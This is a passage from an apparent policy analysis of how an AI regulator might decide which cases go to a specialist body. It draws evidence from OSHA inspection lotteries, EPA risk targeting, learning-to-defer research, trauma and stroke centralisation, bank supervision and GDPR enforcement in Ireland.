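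Each year OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces, all with at least 40 employees and in hazardous industries. It put the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. A local office that couldn't inspect its whole list entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. Because the choice was random, the workplaces that weren't picked were a fair comparison for those that were.

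On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. The researchers then used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have without an inspection and how many an inspection would prevent. The second prediction corresponds to the review gain. They estimated that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. Either rule would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

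Ranking by expected harm did badly in the worked example. It worked well for OSHA because a workplace that OSHA skipped usually got no inspection, so p_L was close to zero and the gain tended to rise with the harm. An AI authority choosing among systems that nobody else will examine could therefore rank them by expected harm and lose little. An authority deciding which cases to take from another regulator can't do this, because the other regulator may handle the most dangerous ones well.

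In one check on the 2007–2010 lists, predicted injuries were a slightly better guide than predicted gain, although the margins of error overlapped. This is probably because injuries are easier to predict. Researchers can count the injuries at a workplace, but they cannot observe the same workplace in the same years both with and without an inspection.

The size of the effect is less certain than the ranking. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports the analysis the team had committed to in advance. That analysis found 4% fewer serious injuries at inspected workplaces, or 0.8 fewer per inspection. Arnold Ventures called this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence" because the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces picked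 by lottery, and they later inspected about a quarter of those not picked. The larger published figure probably reflects an adjustment for this.

A separate evaluation, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration Site-Specific Targeting*, found no statistically significant effect overall. However, it could rule out only a fall in injury rates of more than 40%, so it could easily have missed a 9% fall. The estimate that better targeting would double the benefit was calculated from past records, since OSHA had not tried the new rules.

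An inspection may also have benefits beyond the inspected workplace. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* uses the same lottery to test whether injuries change at the firm's other sites and at neighbouring workplaces. It predicts stronger effects at sites closer to the inspected one in ownership, location and industry. In AI, a review could have especially wide benefits when the fault lies in a general-purpose model, because a repair can reach every product built on it. Officials should include all of those products when they estimate H.

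Firms might respond to targeting by hiding their injuries. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, an older commentary, argued that choosing by injury rate leads inspectors to many compliant firms and misses dangerous ones that under-report. AI incident reports could mislead in the same way, since a developer that monitors its agents carefully will have more to report than one that doesn't. OSHA guarded against under-reporting by adding to its list each year some workplaces that had ignored the survey or reported very few injuries. Johnson and colleagues found no sign of firms adjusting their figures to stay just below the cut-offs, which usually changed every year and depended on injury rates from two years before. A fixed, public scoring formula for AI systems would be much easier to game.

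### Choosing hazardous-waste sites by machine learning

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further than OSHA and field-tested a new rule for choosing which sites to inspect. With researchers from the University of Chicago, it built a model to predict where inspectors would find severe violations of hazardous-waste law. The model learned from 15 years of records, including each site's location, industry and past compliance. According to *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment*, the researchers expected it to raise the hit rate, the share of inspections that uncover a severe violation, by 46%.

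But the records covered only about 2% of sites, and the EPA hadn't picked those sites at random, so a model that predicted well for them might fail elsewhere. Regulators weren't convinced either, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, so the researchers proposed a field test. Inspectors visited sites chosen by the model and sites chosen by the EPA, all from the same pool of large waste producers.

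The model did even better than on the old records, with a hit rate 79% above the EPA's. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, 2018) gives preliminary rates of 40% for the model's choices and 22% for the agency's. At about 1,190 inspections a year, the model would find 214 more severe violators than the EPA, or as many as the EPA with 535 fewer inspections. The EPA then decided to use the approach nationwide.

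The test doesn't show how much harm the extra inspections prevented. A hit rate measures how often inspectors find a fault, which is only part of the review gain, and some faults matter more than others. E&E News' *Watchdog* reports that inspectors found violations at 4,661 of the 5,499 large waste producers they visited between 2020 and 2024. A model that predicted violations of any kind would therefore have flagged almost every site. SIEPR's *Innovations in Environmental Compliance*, a Stanford policy brief, recommends combining such models with local knowledge of which violations matter most.

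Safeguards can reduce the number of violations a model finds. The EPA and the states regulate more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act and can inspect fewer than 10% of them a year, according to Stanford News (2018). Stanford researchers estimated that a model could find more than seven times as many violations with the same number of inspections. When they guaranteed every facility some chance of a visit and allowed for differences in state budgets, they estimated that the model would still find twice as many. Without the guarantee, a facility with a low score would have little fear of inspection. These estimates come from past records, so they are weaker evidence than the hazardous-waste test.

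England's Environment Agency is similarly moving from routine to risk-based inspections, using software that looks for anomalies in companies' waste returns (Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026)). Such rankings help only if inspectors follow them. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed randomised trial that would give the EPA's air pollution inspectors the model's risk scores in stages, to see whether they use them.

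### Deferring cases to experts with limited time

Computer scientists study a similar problem called learning to defer, in which software decides whether a model or one of several human experts should handle each case. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that when one of two decision-makers can take only a fixed share of the cases, it should take those where its expected advantage over the other is largest. If every case has the same stakes and takes the same time, this rule is the same as ranking cases by review gain.

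Their example shows why overall ability is a poor guide. Two language models answered multiple-choice questions. One was right 47% of the time and the other 32%, but the weaker one did better on college chemistry. With more than two decision-makers, the best policy subtracts a penalty, which is again the shadow price, from each one's expected score. The penalty is higher for those in greatest demand. Wu and colleagues' software estimates each penalty by raising it whenever that decision-maker gets more than its share of cases.

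*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for a model and a human expert, with a cut-off based on the difference between their errors on each case. The mathematics is therefore fairly secure, and the hard part is estimating the difference. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), dividing medical cases between doctors and an algorithm by predicted errors did much worse than dividing them by the errors that actually occurred, which nobody can know in advance. The gain of 23.2 in the worked example is likewise an upper limit.

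*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds workload limits for each expert and different costs for different errors, both of which regulators would need. The paper tests its method on applications to open bank accounts, where the main setting treats a missed fraud as about 17 times as costly as a false alarm. The software estimated how likely each of nine analysts was to be right about each alert, then assigned the whole batch at once within everyone's limits. It cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods.

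The nine analysts were simulated because few large public datasets contain decisions by several real experts. The result shows that the method works if real analysts err roughly as the simulation assumed. The method also had about 2,900 past decisions from each simulated analyst to learn from.

Some deferral methods need every expert's opinion on every training case, so regulators collecting records for them would need several authorities to review each AI system. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tests a method that asks at most one expert about each case and reaches the same accuracy with far fewer opinions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows for experts whose accuracy and availability change with workload or fatigue. A specialist body may skim files as its queue grows, in which case p_S would fall and an estimate from a quiet year would be too high.

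### What an AI regulator would have to measure

OSHA had comparable injury counts for tens of thousands of workplaces a year, whether or not it had inspected them, and the EPA had 15 years of inspection records. An AI regulator has nothing similar. Reporting rules with high thresholds bring in few incidents, and many harms are never traced to an AI tool. Old records also lose value quickly when developers replace their models every few months.

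Wu and colleagues' method assumes that the right answer eventually becomes known. But a regulator that clears an AI system rarely finds out whether it was right to do so, and it does not know what another authority would have found. To estimate p_L and p_S, two authorities would have to review the same systems separately, and there seems to be no published exercise of this kind for AI.

Regulators could make a first estimate of how often each body finds faults without waiting for real accidents. They could plant a known fault in each of 20 AI systems and give all 20 to both bodies. If the ordinary body found four faults and the specialist found 14, the gap would be too large to be chance, and officials would know they had a type A case. If the counts were 16 and 14, chance could easily explain the difference, and officials couldn't identify a type D case from the exercise. They could reasonably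 leave such cases with the ordinary body, since a transfer takes time and has no clear benefit. Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones, so both estimates would be somewhat high.

The other missing figure, t, only requires staff to record the hours they spend on each case.

A specialist body could also copy OSHA's lottery. In the worked example, it can review four of the ten symptom-checking apps. If it drew those four by lot and tracked complaints and injuries for all ten, it would learn how much its reviews help, though with so few cases a month this would take years. The lottery would sacrifice almost nothing, because officials had no good reason to prefer one of those apps to another.

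## Do patients do better when hard cases go to specialist centres?

AI regulators lack the records needed to estimate a review gain. Medical researchers have made the equivalent estimate many times, because they can count how many similar patients die at each kind of hospital. The results generally favour specialist centres for serious injuries, strokes and some rare operations, but some patients gain almost nothing. One English reform at first made no measurable difference to deaths, probably because too few patients reached the specialists.

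### Trauma centres

A trauma centre is a hospital that keeps surgeons and operating theatres ready for badly injured people, and Level I is the highest American grade. *A national evaluation of the effect of trauma-center care on mortality* (MacKenzie and colleagues, 2006) compared 18 Level I centres with 51 hospitals that had no trauma centre, across 14 states. The study had complete records for 1,104 adults who died in hospital and 4,087 who left alive, all with moderate to severe injuries.

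Raw death rates would mislead, because ambulances tend to take the worst injured to trauma centres. The researchers therefore used propensity-score weighting. They estimated how likely each patient was to go to a trauma centre, based on recorded characteristics, then adjusted how much each patient counted until those characteristics were similar in the two groups. After adjustment, 7.6% of patients died in hospital at the trauma centres and 9.5% at the others. Within a year, the figures were 10.4% and 13.8%, or about one fewer death for every 29 patients treated at a trauma centre. The margin of error was wide, and the true relative reduction in hospital deaths could be anywhere between 2% and 34%.

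The weighting can't correct for anything missing from the records. If paramedics chose a trauma centre because they noticed that a patient was in worse shape than the records suggest, the centres would look less effective than they are.

Nearly all of the benefit seems to have gone to the more severely injured, so a trauma system depends on getting the right patients to the centre. Results elsewhere vary. *Changing the System*, a paper on English trauma care, cites research in the Australian state of Victoria, where the odds of death fell by 38% in the five years after a trauma system began. At one new English centre, deaths rose just after its 2012 launch and survival then improved only slightly, according to *A profile of a major trauma centre of North West England*. A recent review, *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems*, describes large regional differences in mortality, which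 Canadian researchers attribute mainly to poor access in rural areas.

### Missing severe cases or flooding the centre

Ambulance crews have a few minutes to decide where to take an injured patient, and they can err in two ways. *Under-triage* is the share of seriously injured patients taken to an ordinary hospital. *Over-triage* is the share of patients with lesser injuries taken to a trauma centre unnecessarily. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the American targets as at most 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. The targets deliberately allow more over-triage because a seriously injured patient taken to an ordinary hospital may die, while an unnecessary trip to a trauma centre mostly wastes time and money. But sending everyone to the top centres would also lead to deaths. CDC, the US public health agency, warns that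 it would leave less room for the patients who need them.

Real trauma systems miss far more than 5% of severe cases. A review cited by Newgard and colleagues found under-triage of 14% to 34% and over-triage of 12% to 31%. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, no trauma system that includes all hospitals meets the American limit, or even the looser Dutch limit of 10%, while keeping over-triage acceptable.

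The figure was much higher in Ontario. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) covered 281,268 injured people between 2009 and 2020, and 63.5% of those with severe injuries went first to an ordinary hospital. Some of the patients who did so lived too far from a trauma centre or made their own way to hospital, and some were transferred to one later.

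Specialists can see fewer than half of the severe cases and still spend much of their time on minor ones. In Ontario, only 12.3% of patients with minor injuries went straight to a trauma centre, but they made up 52.9% of the patients who did, because minor injuries are so much more common than severe ones. Out of 1,000 injured people in Ontario, about 130 had severe injuries. A system that exactly met the American targets would send about 124 of them to the trauma centre, along with 305 of the other 870, so seven in ten arrivals would not need to be there. If serious faults are rarer among AI incident reports than severe injuries are among Ontario's patients, a specialist AI body would receive an even higher share of minor cases.

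With a given set of criteria, officials can reduce under-triage only by accepting more over-triage, but better criteria can reduce both. When Ontario introduced new criteria in 2015, under-triage fell at once by about 15%, with no matching rise in over-triage. Under-triage then rose by 2.4% a year, fast enough to undo about two-thirds of the improvement in five years. Tillmann and colleagues suspect that paramedics gradually went back to choosing the patients who looked badly hurt to them. They had no ambulance records to check this, but they recommend regular feedback to crews as well as better criteria.

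The patients whom crews miss often don't look like emergencies. In Norway in 2023, 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients arrived without a trauma team waiting, according to *The Norwegian national trauma registry*. Of the 38 who died, 36 were over 64 and 37 had been injured in low-energy falls. An 80-year-old who has slipped in the kitchen may be bleeding inside the skull and still talk with the crew.

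### Two rules for stroke patients

Before 2010, ambulances in London and Greater Manchester took people with a suspected stroke to the nearest emergency department. That year, both regions set up a few specialist units to care for patients during the first 72 hours, with rapid brain scans and drugs that dissolve clots. The regions used different rules to decide which patients went to these units.

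London's ambulances took everyone with a suspected stroke to one of eight units, none more than 30 minutes away. Greater Manchester originally planned to admit everyone too, but its planners worried about longer journeys and about getting patients back to their local hospitals. They had also come to see the units as places to give clot-dissolving drugs, which must start within about four hours of the first symptoms. Only patients who could arrive in that time went to the units, and the rest went to one of ten district centres.

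In *Impact of centralising acute stroke services in English metropolitan areas*, Morris, Hunter and colleagues (2014) analysed 258,915 stroke admissions from before and after London and Greater Manchester centralised acute stroke care. They compared the change in each region with the change in the rest of England, so that improvements happening everywhere didn't count as effects of centralisation. In London, deaths within 90 days fell by 1.1 percentage points more than elsewhere, or 168 fewer deaths in 21 months. In Greater Manchester, the change in deaths was no different from the rest of England, although hospital stays shortened by two days more. The records didn't include stroke severity, so the researchers couldn't rule out that London's patients had milder strokes, but separate audit data showed no sign of this.

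Greater Manchester opened its specialist units to all stroke patients in 2015. Morris, Ramsay and colleagues (2019), in *Impact and sustainability of centralising acute stroke services in English metropolitan areas*, found that the death rate then fell by 1.3 percentage points more than elsewhere, a result just short of statistical significance. Among patients who reached a specialist unit, the extra fall was 1.8 points, or 69 fewer deaths a year. The overall figure is a safer guide, because the patients who reached a unit may have been stronger to begin with, though it rests on only one year of data after the change. London kept its lower death rate until at least 2016, when the data end.

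| | London from 2010 | Greater Manchester, 2010–2015 | Greater Manchester from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who goes to a specialist unit | Everyone with a suspected stroke | Those who can arrive within four hours of the first symptoms | Everyone with a suspected stroke |
| Opening hours | Eight units, always open | One always open; two open 7am–7pm on weekdays | One always open; two open 7am–11pm every day |
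| Share of stroke patients treated in a unit | 93% | 39% at first | 86% |
| Deaths within 90 days, compared with the trend elsewhere | 1.1 points lower | No significant difference | 1.3 points lower (borderline) |

The original Manchester rule failed partly because people didn't follow it. In its first year, 36% of the patients who arrived within four hours didn't go to a specialist unit. Fulop, Ramsay and colleagues interviewed 125 people involved in the two reforms and read 653 documents to find out why (*Explaining outcomes in major system change*, 2016). London ambulance crews only had to decide whether the patient was probably having a stroke, while Manchester crews also had to find out when the symptoms began, estimate whether they could arrive in time and remember which units were open. Manchester also launched the system in phases, so the instructions kept changing. One stroke doctor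 there admitted not understanding "who's supposed to be going here and who's supposed to be going there".

London also prepared its hospitals more strictly. Organisers postponed the launch by several weeks until all eight units were ready, then opened them on the same day. Hospitals had to meet detailed staffing standards to open a unit and could lose extra funding if they later fell short. Greater Manchester's leaders thought that linking money to standards would seem punitive. Fulop and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to follow a simple rule that includes everyone, but they can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the money or the single launch date. Their interviewees also already knew which reform had gone better.

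The four-hour limit seems to have been based on too narrow an idea of how specialists help. Patients in the units also got faster scans and earlier checks by specialist staff, and Morris and colleagues cite evidence that these affect survival separately from the drugs. Planners had chosen patients who could get one known benefit and excluded others who would have gained in different ways. An AI referral rule based only on hacking ability could have the same flaw.

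London's reform may have worsened stroke care at the hospitals that were supposed to stop providing it. Friebel, Hauck and Aylin (2018), in *Centralisation of acute stroke services in London*, found that 15% of patients were still going to hospital groups without a specialist unit two years later. At those groups, six of the seven indicators the researchers tracked got worse, including deaths within 30 days. The researchers couldn't tell whether care had deteriorated, the remaining patients were more complex or the records had changed.

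### Busy and quiet hospitals

Birkmeyer and colleagues (2002) studied whether patients were less likely to die at hospitals that performed an operation more often. The study covered 14 high-risk operations and about 2.5 million patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Hoffman's commentary on it, *Hospital Volume and Surgical Mortality* (2002), reports that death rates were lower at busier hospitals for all 14 operations. After removal of part of the pancreas, 16.3% of patients died at the quietest hospitals and 3.8% at the busiest. After surgery on a neck artery to prevent strokes, 1.7% died at the quietest and 1.5% at the busiest.

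The number of lives at stake depends on how common an operation is, as well as on the gap in death rates between hospitals. Raising the hospitals that did the fewest of these operations to the standard of those that did the most would have saved 32 pancreas patients a year and 314 heart bypass patients. The gap for bypass surgery was under two percentage points, but the operation is much more common. A specialist centre with few beds should still take the pancreas patients first, since going there reduces each patient's risk of death by more.

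The link between volume and survival has at least two possible explanations: surgeons may improve with practice, or good hospitals may attract more patients. An early paper, *Should operations be regionalized?*, raised both and argued that the data supported concentrating certain operations whichever was true. The explanation makes no difference to a patient choosing between two existing hospitals, but a government that designates a mediocre hospital as a specialist centre and sends it patients is relying on practice to improve it.

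Several studies suggest that the raw gap in outcomes between high- and low-volume hospitals overstates the effect of practice. *Variation in Annual Volume at a University Hospital Does Not Predict Mortality* (Mukhtar, Kattan and Harris, 2009) looked at 511 pancreatic operations at one San Francisco hospital and found that patients did no better in busy years than in quiet ones. That is a weak test, because surgeons don't lose their skill in one slow year. A study of 261,412 patients gives stronger evidence. It accounted for the fact that patients at the same hospital share its strengths and weaknesses, and it found no link between volume and deaths for four operations, including pancreatic surgery, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Hospital procedure volume should not be used as a measure*.

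*Comparison of Mortality Risk With Different Surgeon and Hospital Operative Volumes* used the records of 9,136 Medicare patients to imitate four randomised trials of pancreatic surgery. In one, the risk of death within 90 days was 5.2% with a busy surgeon and 7.9% with a less busy one. In another, the risks were 7.2% and 7.8%. The margins of error overlapped in all four trials.

There is also evidence that concentrating operations helps. Between 1999 and 2008, the number of American hospitals that performed pancreatic surgery fell by a quarter while the number of patients rose by half. Deaths after surgery fell by 19%, and *Teaching modern pancreatic surgery*, a review, attributes about two-thirds of that fall to the concentration. It also attributes half of the effect of hospital volume to the surgeon's own volume, which suggests that practice matters. Concentration probably helps with the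 hardest operations, but by less than the 12.5-point gap in death rates between the busiest and quietest hospitals.

### Distance and unequal access

Centralisation lengthens patients' journeys, though in London the average ambulance journey for stroke patients rose only from 14 to 16 minutes. *Hyper-Acute Stroke Systems of Care and Workflow* gives the city's population as 8.17 million in 1,572 square kilometres, so eight units could cover it. Patients and carers said that better care outweighed the longer journey, according to *Centralising stroke services can save lives*, a summary from the British health research funder NIHR. London's experience is weak evidence for rural areas, where the journey might take up the hours in which treatment works.

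When patients and doctors choose the hospital themselves, many patients never reach a high-volume one. In four southern California counties, 41% of pancreatic operations between 2012 and 2015 took place at low-volume hospitals, according to *Exploring the Surgical Outcomes of Pancreatic Cancer Resections*. In Riverside County the share was 90%. *Disparities in Pancreatic Cancer Treatment and Outcomes* cites a study in which 36% of white patients had a high-volume surgeon at a high-volume hospital, compared with 19% of Asian and Hispanic patients and 10% of African American patients. Income and insurance didn't fully explain the difference. Voluntary referral between AI authorities could be just as uneven, because it relies on the weakest offices to recognise a hard case.

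### What carries over to AI oversight

The stroke reforms support giving local officials a rule they can apply with the facts they have on the first day. In the earlier example of the hospital triage tool, officials could easily tell whether a patient had died after the AI tool ranked them, but the facts that decide jurisdiction under EU law, such as whether the tool is a medical device, may take longer to establish. The specialist body can sort cases more finely by review gain once they reach it.

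London could include every stroke patient because it had built enough units. An AI body with a few dozen technical staff would need to choose a narrower category, small enough that it could at least look at every case. Like London, it should check that it has the staff before cases start arriving. London's patients moved to a stroke unit near home, or went home, after at most 72 hours with the specialists. An AI body that returned each case promptly would free its own staff and help the local authority keep up its skills.

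Other features of medicine don't carry over to AI oversight. An ambulance patient gets a scan soon after arriving, but an AI file can be sent instantly and still wait months for review. A company may not want the reviewer most likely to find a problem, as a patient would. AI models also change much faster than strokes do, so a reviewer's experience may go out of date sooner than a doctor's.

The biggest difference from AI oversight is that hospitals find out what happened to their patients. English researchers could link every stroke admission to the national death records, and they had enough patients to detect small effects. A study needs about 25,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 19% at the usual significance level. It would need only about 90 in each group to detect a gap as wide as the one Birkmeyer and colleagues found for pancreatic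 surgery. A specialist AI body that closed 100 cases a year could therefore confirm only a very large advantage over the ordinary authority, even if it learned how every case turned out.

An AI authority usually won't learn which serious cases it wrongly left to others. Even in medicine, missed cases are found only when somebody looks for them, and Norway's figure of 254 comes only from hospitals that systematically searched for such patients. The authority could calculate its rate of under-triage only by randomly checking the cases it had left to others.

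## Do regulators do better when supervision is centralised?

English researchers could judge stroke centres by counting deaths, but there is no equally clear measure of how well regulators perform. American bank supervision still offers a useful comparison, because two supervisors take turns examining the same bank.

### One bank, two examiners

Most American commercial banks hold a state charter, and both state and federal authorities supervise them. In 1994 Congress decided to spare these banks from two examinations in the same year, so state examiners now alternate with federal ones from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They switch every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Because the schedule is fixed, a federal examiner is no more likely than a state one to arrive when a bank is in trouble. Any lasting difference between their verdicts should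 therefore come from the examiners.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare state and federal examiners, who end each examination by rating the bank on the same scale from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern). Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. The paper's 2013 draft, which covers examinations from 1996 to 2010, shows that federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, but only 45% of upgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened after a federal examination and partly recovered after a state one. The gap was widest in the score for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

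Banks reacted to the stricter examiner. During federal turns, they held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower returns. Some started to adjust their books two quarters before the federal team was due. Banks' lending grew at the same rate under both examiners.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked why state examiners were softer, and found that the local economy was the best predictor. When a state's unemployment rose by one standard deviation, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones widened by about half, presumably because a tough rating can reduce local jobs and lending. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, came closer to the federal standard, but the number of examiners per bank made no detectable difference. A legislature may therefore be wrong to judge an AI authority by its headcount. The researchers found no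 sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. States whose examiners often moved into finance were stricter, perhaps because those states had hired better people.

The state agencies' professional association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, objected to an early draft in a letter (CSBS, 2012). It argued that state and federal examiners share findings and often work together, so nobody can credit a rating to one side. But cooperation should make the two sets of ratings more alike, so it can't easily explain why they differ. The association's better argument was that ratings require judgement, and a harsher rating is not automatically correct. It added that federal agencies had supervised the biggest banks that needed rescuing in 2008 and had never classed any of them as a problem.

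Later events partly support the stricter view. Banks were more likely to end up in severe distress if federal examiners had rated them much more harshly than state examiners had. A gap one standard deviation wider went with a 40% higher likelihood of severe distress. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues concede that they can't show that leniency caused the trouble, and that an economy with no failing banks would probably be taking too little risk. They wrote in the 2013 draft that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" regulation, but in the published version only that it "may" do so.

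The rotation itself seems to have weakened supervision. Before it began, both supervisors oversaw each bank continuously. Afterwards, state-chartered banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. This is what one would expect if the stricter supervisor had usually prevailed when both were present.

### The European Central Bank's large banks

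In November 2014 the euro area transferred supervision of its most important banks from national authorities to the European Central Bank (ECB). These banks had just come through a financial crisis in which many national supervisors had acted late. A bank qualifies for ECB supervision if its assets exceed €30 billion, or if they exceed 20% of its country's GDP and are at least €5 billion, according to *Single Supervisory Mechanism*, a guide from Germany's central bank. It can also qualify because of its importance to the economy, its cross-border business or a public rescue. The ECB lists 110 banks under its direct supervision.

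A size threshold is easy to apply, but it assigns some banks to the wrong supervisor, so the law allows exceptions in both directions. The ECB's *Organisation of supervision and oversight for less significant institutions* explains that the ECB can take over a smaller bank in exceptional cases to ensure consistently high supervisory standards. According to the ECB's *Significance Assessment*, this power became the legal ground in 2025 for supervising a Lithuanian bank that had previously qualified as one of the country's three most significant. ECB (2018) said that a very small bank that meets the criteria might stay with its national authority, because that authority may be better equipped to supervise it. In terms of the earlier worked example, the ECB can decline a case in which its review gain would be negative.

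Transferring a bank to ECB supervision takes time. The ECB reviews every bank's status at least once a year and must take over supervision of a newly significant bank within 12 months of notifying it. As part of the transfer, the bank goes through a check of its loans and a stress test, so the ECB starts with its own assessment of the bank.

Moving a case also risks losing what local officials know about it. The ECB deals with this through joint supervisory teams, which combine its own staff with supervisors from a bank's home country and other euro-area countries where the bank has subsidiaries.

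### What changed after the move

Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, used Germany's credit register to find firms that borrowed both from a bank that moved to ECB supervision and from one that stayed with the national supervisor. They compared the risk weights the two banks gave to loans to the same firm. A risk weight is the share of a loan that counts when a bank works out how much capital it must hold. Large banks calculate these weights with their own models, and the supervisor can reject the result.

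After the move, risk weights on loans to the same firms rose by about seven percentage points at banks supervised by the ECB, relative to other banks. With a capital requirement of 10.5%, a bank that had lent €100 million would need €5.25 million of its own funds behind the loan at a risk weight of 50%, and about €6 million at 57%.

Earlier records suggest that the ECB was correcting a bias rather than simply being harsh. Before 2014, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrowers, although their loss rates on those loans were 0.6 points higher. National supervisors had accepted figures that made the biggest banks look safer than they were. If they had been protecting the local economy, as American state examiners seem to have done, one would expect them to have been lenient with troubled banks, but they weren't. German supervisors may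 instead have been too close to large banks.

Reported risk weights also rose more at banks whose joint teams had a smaller share of home-country staff, which supports the same conclusion. That share can differ between banks of similar size, depending on whether their foreign subsidiaries are inside or outside the euro area.

Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the ECB, as central supervisor, treats banks more equally but knows less about them. The smaller banks' risk models became better at telling good borrowers from bad ones, while models at the ECB's banks became worse at this for safer loans. This makes it harder to say how many home-country officials a team should have, because the people with the most local knowledge may also be the most lenient.

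Tighter supervision hurt borrowers. Banks supervised by the ECB cut their lending to the same firm by about 10% more than other banks did, and firms that depended on them invested less and employed fewer people. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017), in *The unintended consequences of the launch of the single supervisory mechanism*, also found that large banks cut lending more than smaller ones around the mechanism's launch, to shrink their balance sheets and raise their capital ratios. Some of the risk moved to banks under national supervision, which in Germany ended up with nearly all the riskier corporate bonds that banks held. Small banks are easier to wind up if they fail, but they may also be worse at managing risky loans.

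Studies that cover more countries find a similar pattern, but their results on lending are less negative. Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking*, used loan records from 15 countries and concluded that central supervision tends to reduce risk-taking. As a check, they compared each country's three smallest ECB-supervised banks with its three largest nationally supervised ones, which are close in size. *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking*, which also draws on 15 credit registers, reports that banks lent less to risky firms but more to firms that paid on time, especially in countries under financial stress.

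*The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers* (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026), the most recent of these studies, followed euro-area banks from 2010 to 2021. Banks under the ECB took less risk, and their lending grew more slowly but more steadily. Lending steadied most in countries whose own supervisors had been weak, which fits the idea that a specialist helps most where the ordinary body performs badly. Smaller banks left with national supervisors lent more in countries where the ECB oversaw a larger share of the banking system. Baum and colleagues treat this as a benefit that spread to the smaller banks, though the German findings raise the possibility that risky borrowers had moved to them.

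Researchers still disagree about why central supervision works. Altavilla and colleagues list supervisors' skill, resources and incentives among the reasons, as well as the quality of a country's institutions. *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* credits the quality of institutions and the importance of the bank. The reason matters for AI because a government can match the ECB's skill by lending experts to local authorities, but can match its distance from local interests only by moving the decision to a central body.

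Supervision can also get worse when supervisors are farther from the firms they oversee. Baum and colleagues cite an American study in which banks became more likely to fail after supervisors closed field offices, and a Chinese one in which moving supervision from the national level down to cities increased enforcement.

### Ireland and the technology companies

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, if a company handles the data of people in several countries, the authority in the country of its main establishment leads the case. Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their main European establishment in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads cases involving most of the largest technology firms. An Austrian can complain about Facebook to the Austrian authority, but the Irish commission investigates and drafts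 the decision. The other authorities concerned then have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a vote that binds the Irish commission.

The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule concentrated cases in Ireland without first building up the Irish regulator. Lawmakers wanted each company to deal with one authority, and companies had chosen Ireland for reasons unrelated to its skill in data protection. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had 85 staff at the end of 2017 and 110 a year later, when it was already responsible for supervising several of the richest companies in the world. For 2020 it asked the Irish government for an extra €5.9 million and received €1.6 million.

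Enforcement was slow. On the day the GDPR took effect, the privacy group noyb filed complaints about the terms Facebook and Instagram imposed on their users. The Irish regulator announced fines totalling €390 million for the two services in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved.

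Other authorities also repeatedly wanted tougher decisions. In its draft decision on WhatsApp, the Irish regulator proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected to parts of the draft, the board intervened, and the final fine in September 2021 was €225 million. In the case on Meta's data transfers to the United States, Ireland proposed no fine. The board told it to impose one, and in May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine so far under the GDPR.

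The Irish regulator rejected the charge of inaction. It said its critics had miscounted and it had closed most of the complaints it received, and it argued that large inquiries must follow fair procedures to survive in court. On the Meta transfers, it pointed out that only four of 47 authorities had objected to the absence of a fine. By its own reckoning, it accounted for two-thirds of the value of all data protection fines in Europe in 2022. That figure is a weaker defence than it looks, because Ireland has the companies that can pay the biggest fines and the board had pushed some of the amounts up. The point about courts is fairer, because a company with billions at stake will contest every step, and an authority handling only small cases would have looked much quicker.

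Some of the delay came from the rules. *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, a briefing from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, says differences in national procedure have undermined the lead-authority system. Until now, authorities have disagreed on what counts as a valid complaint, according to MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases*.

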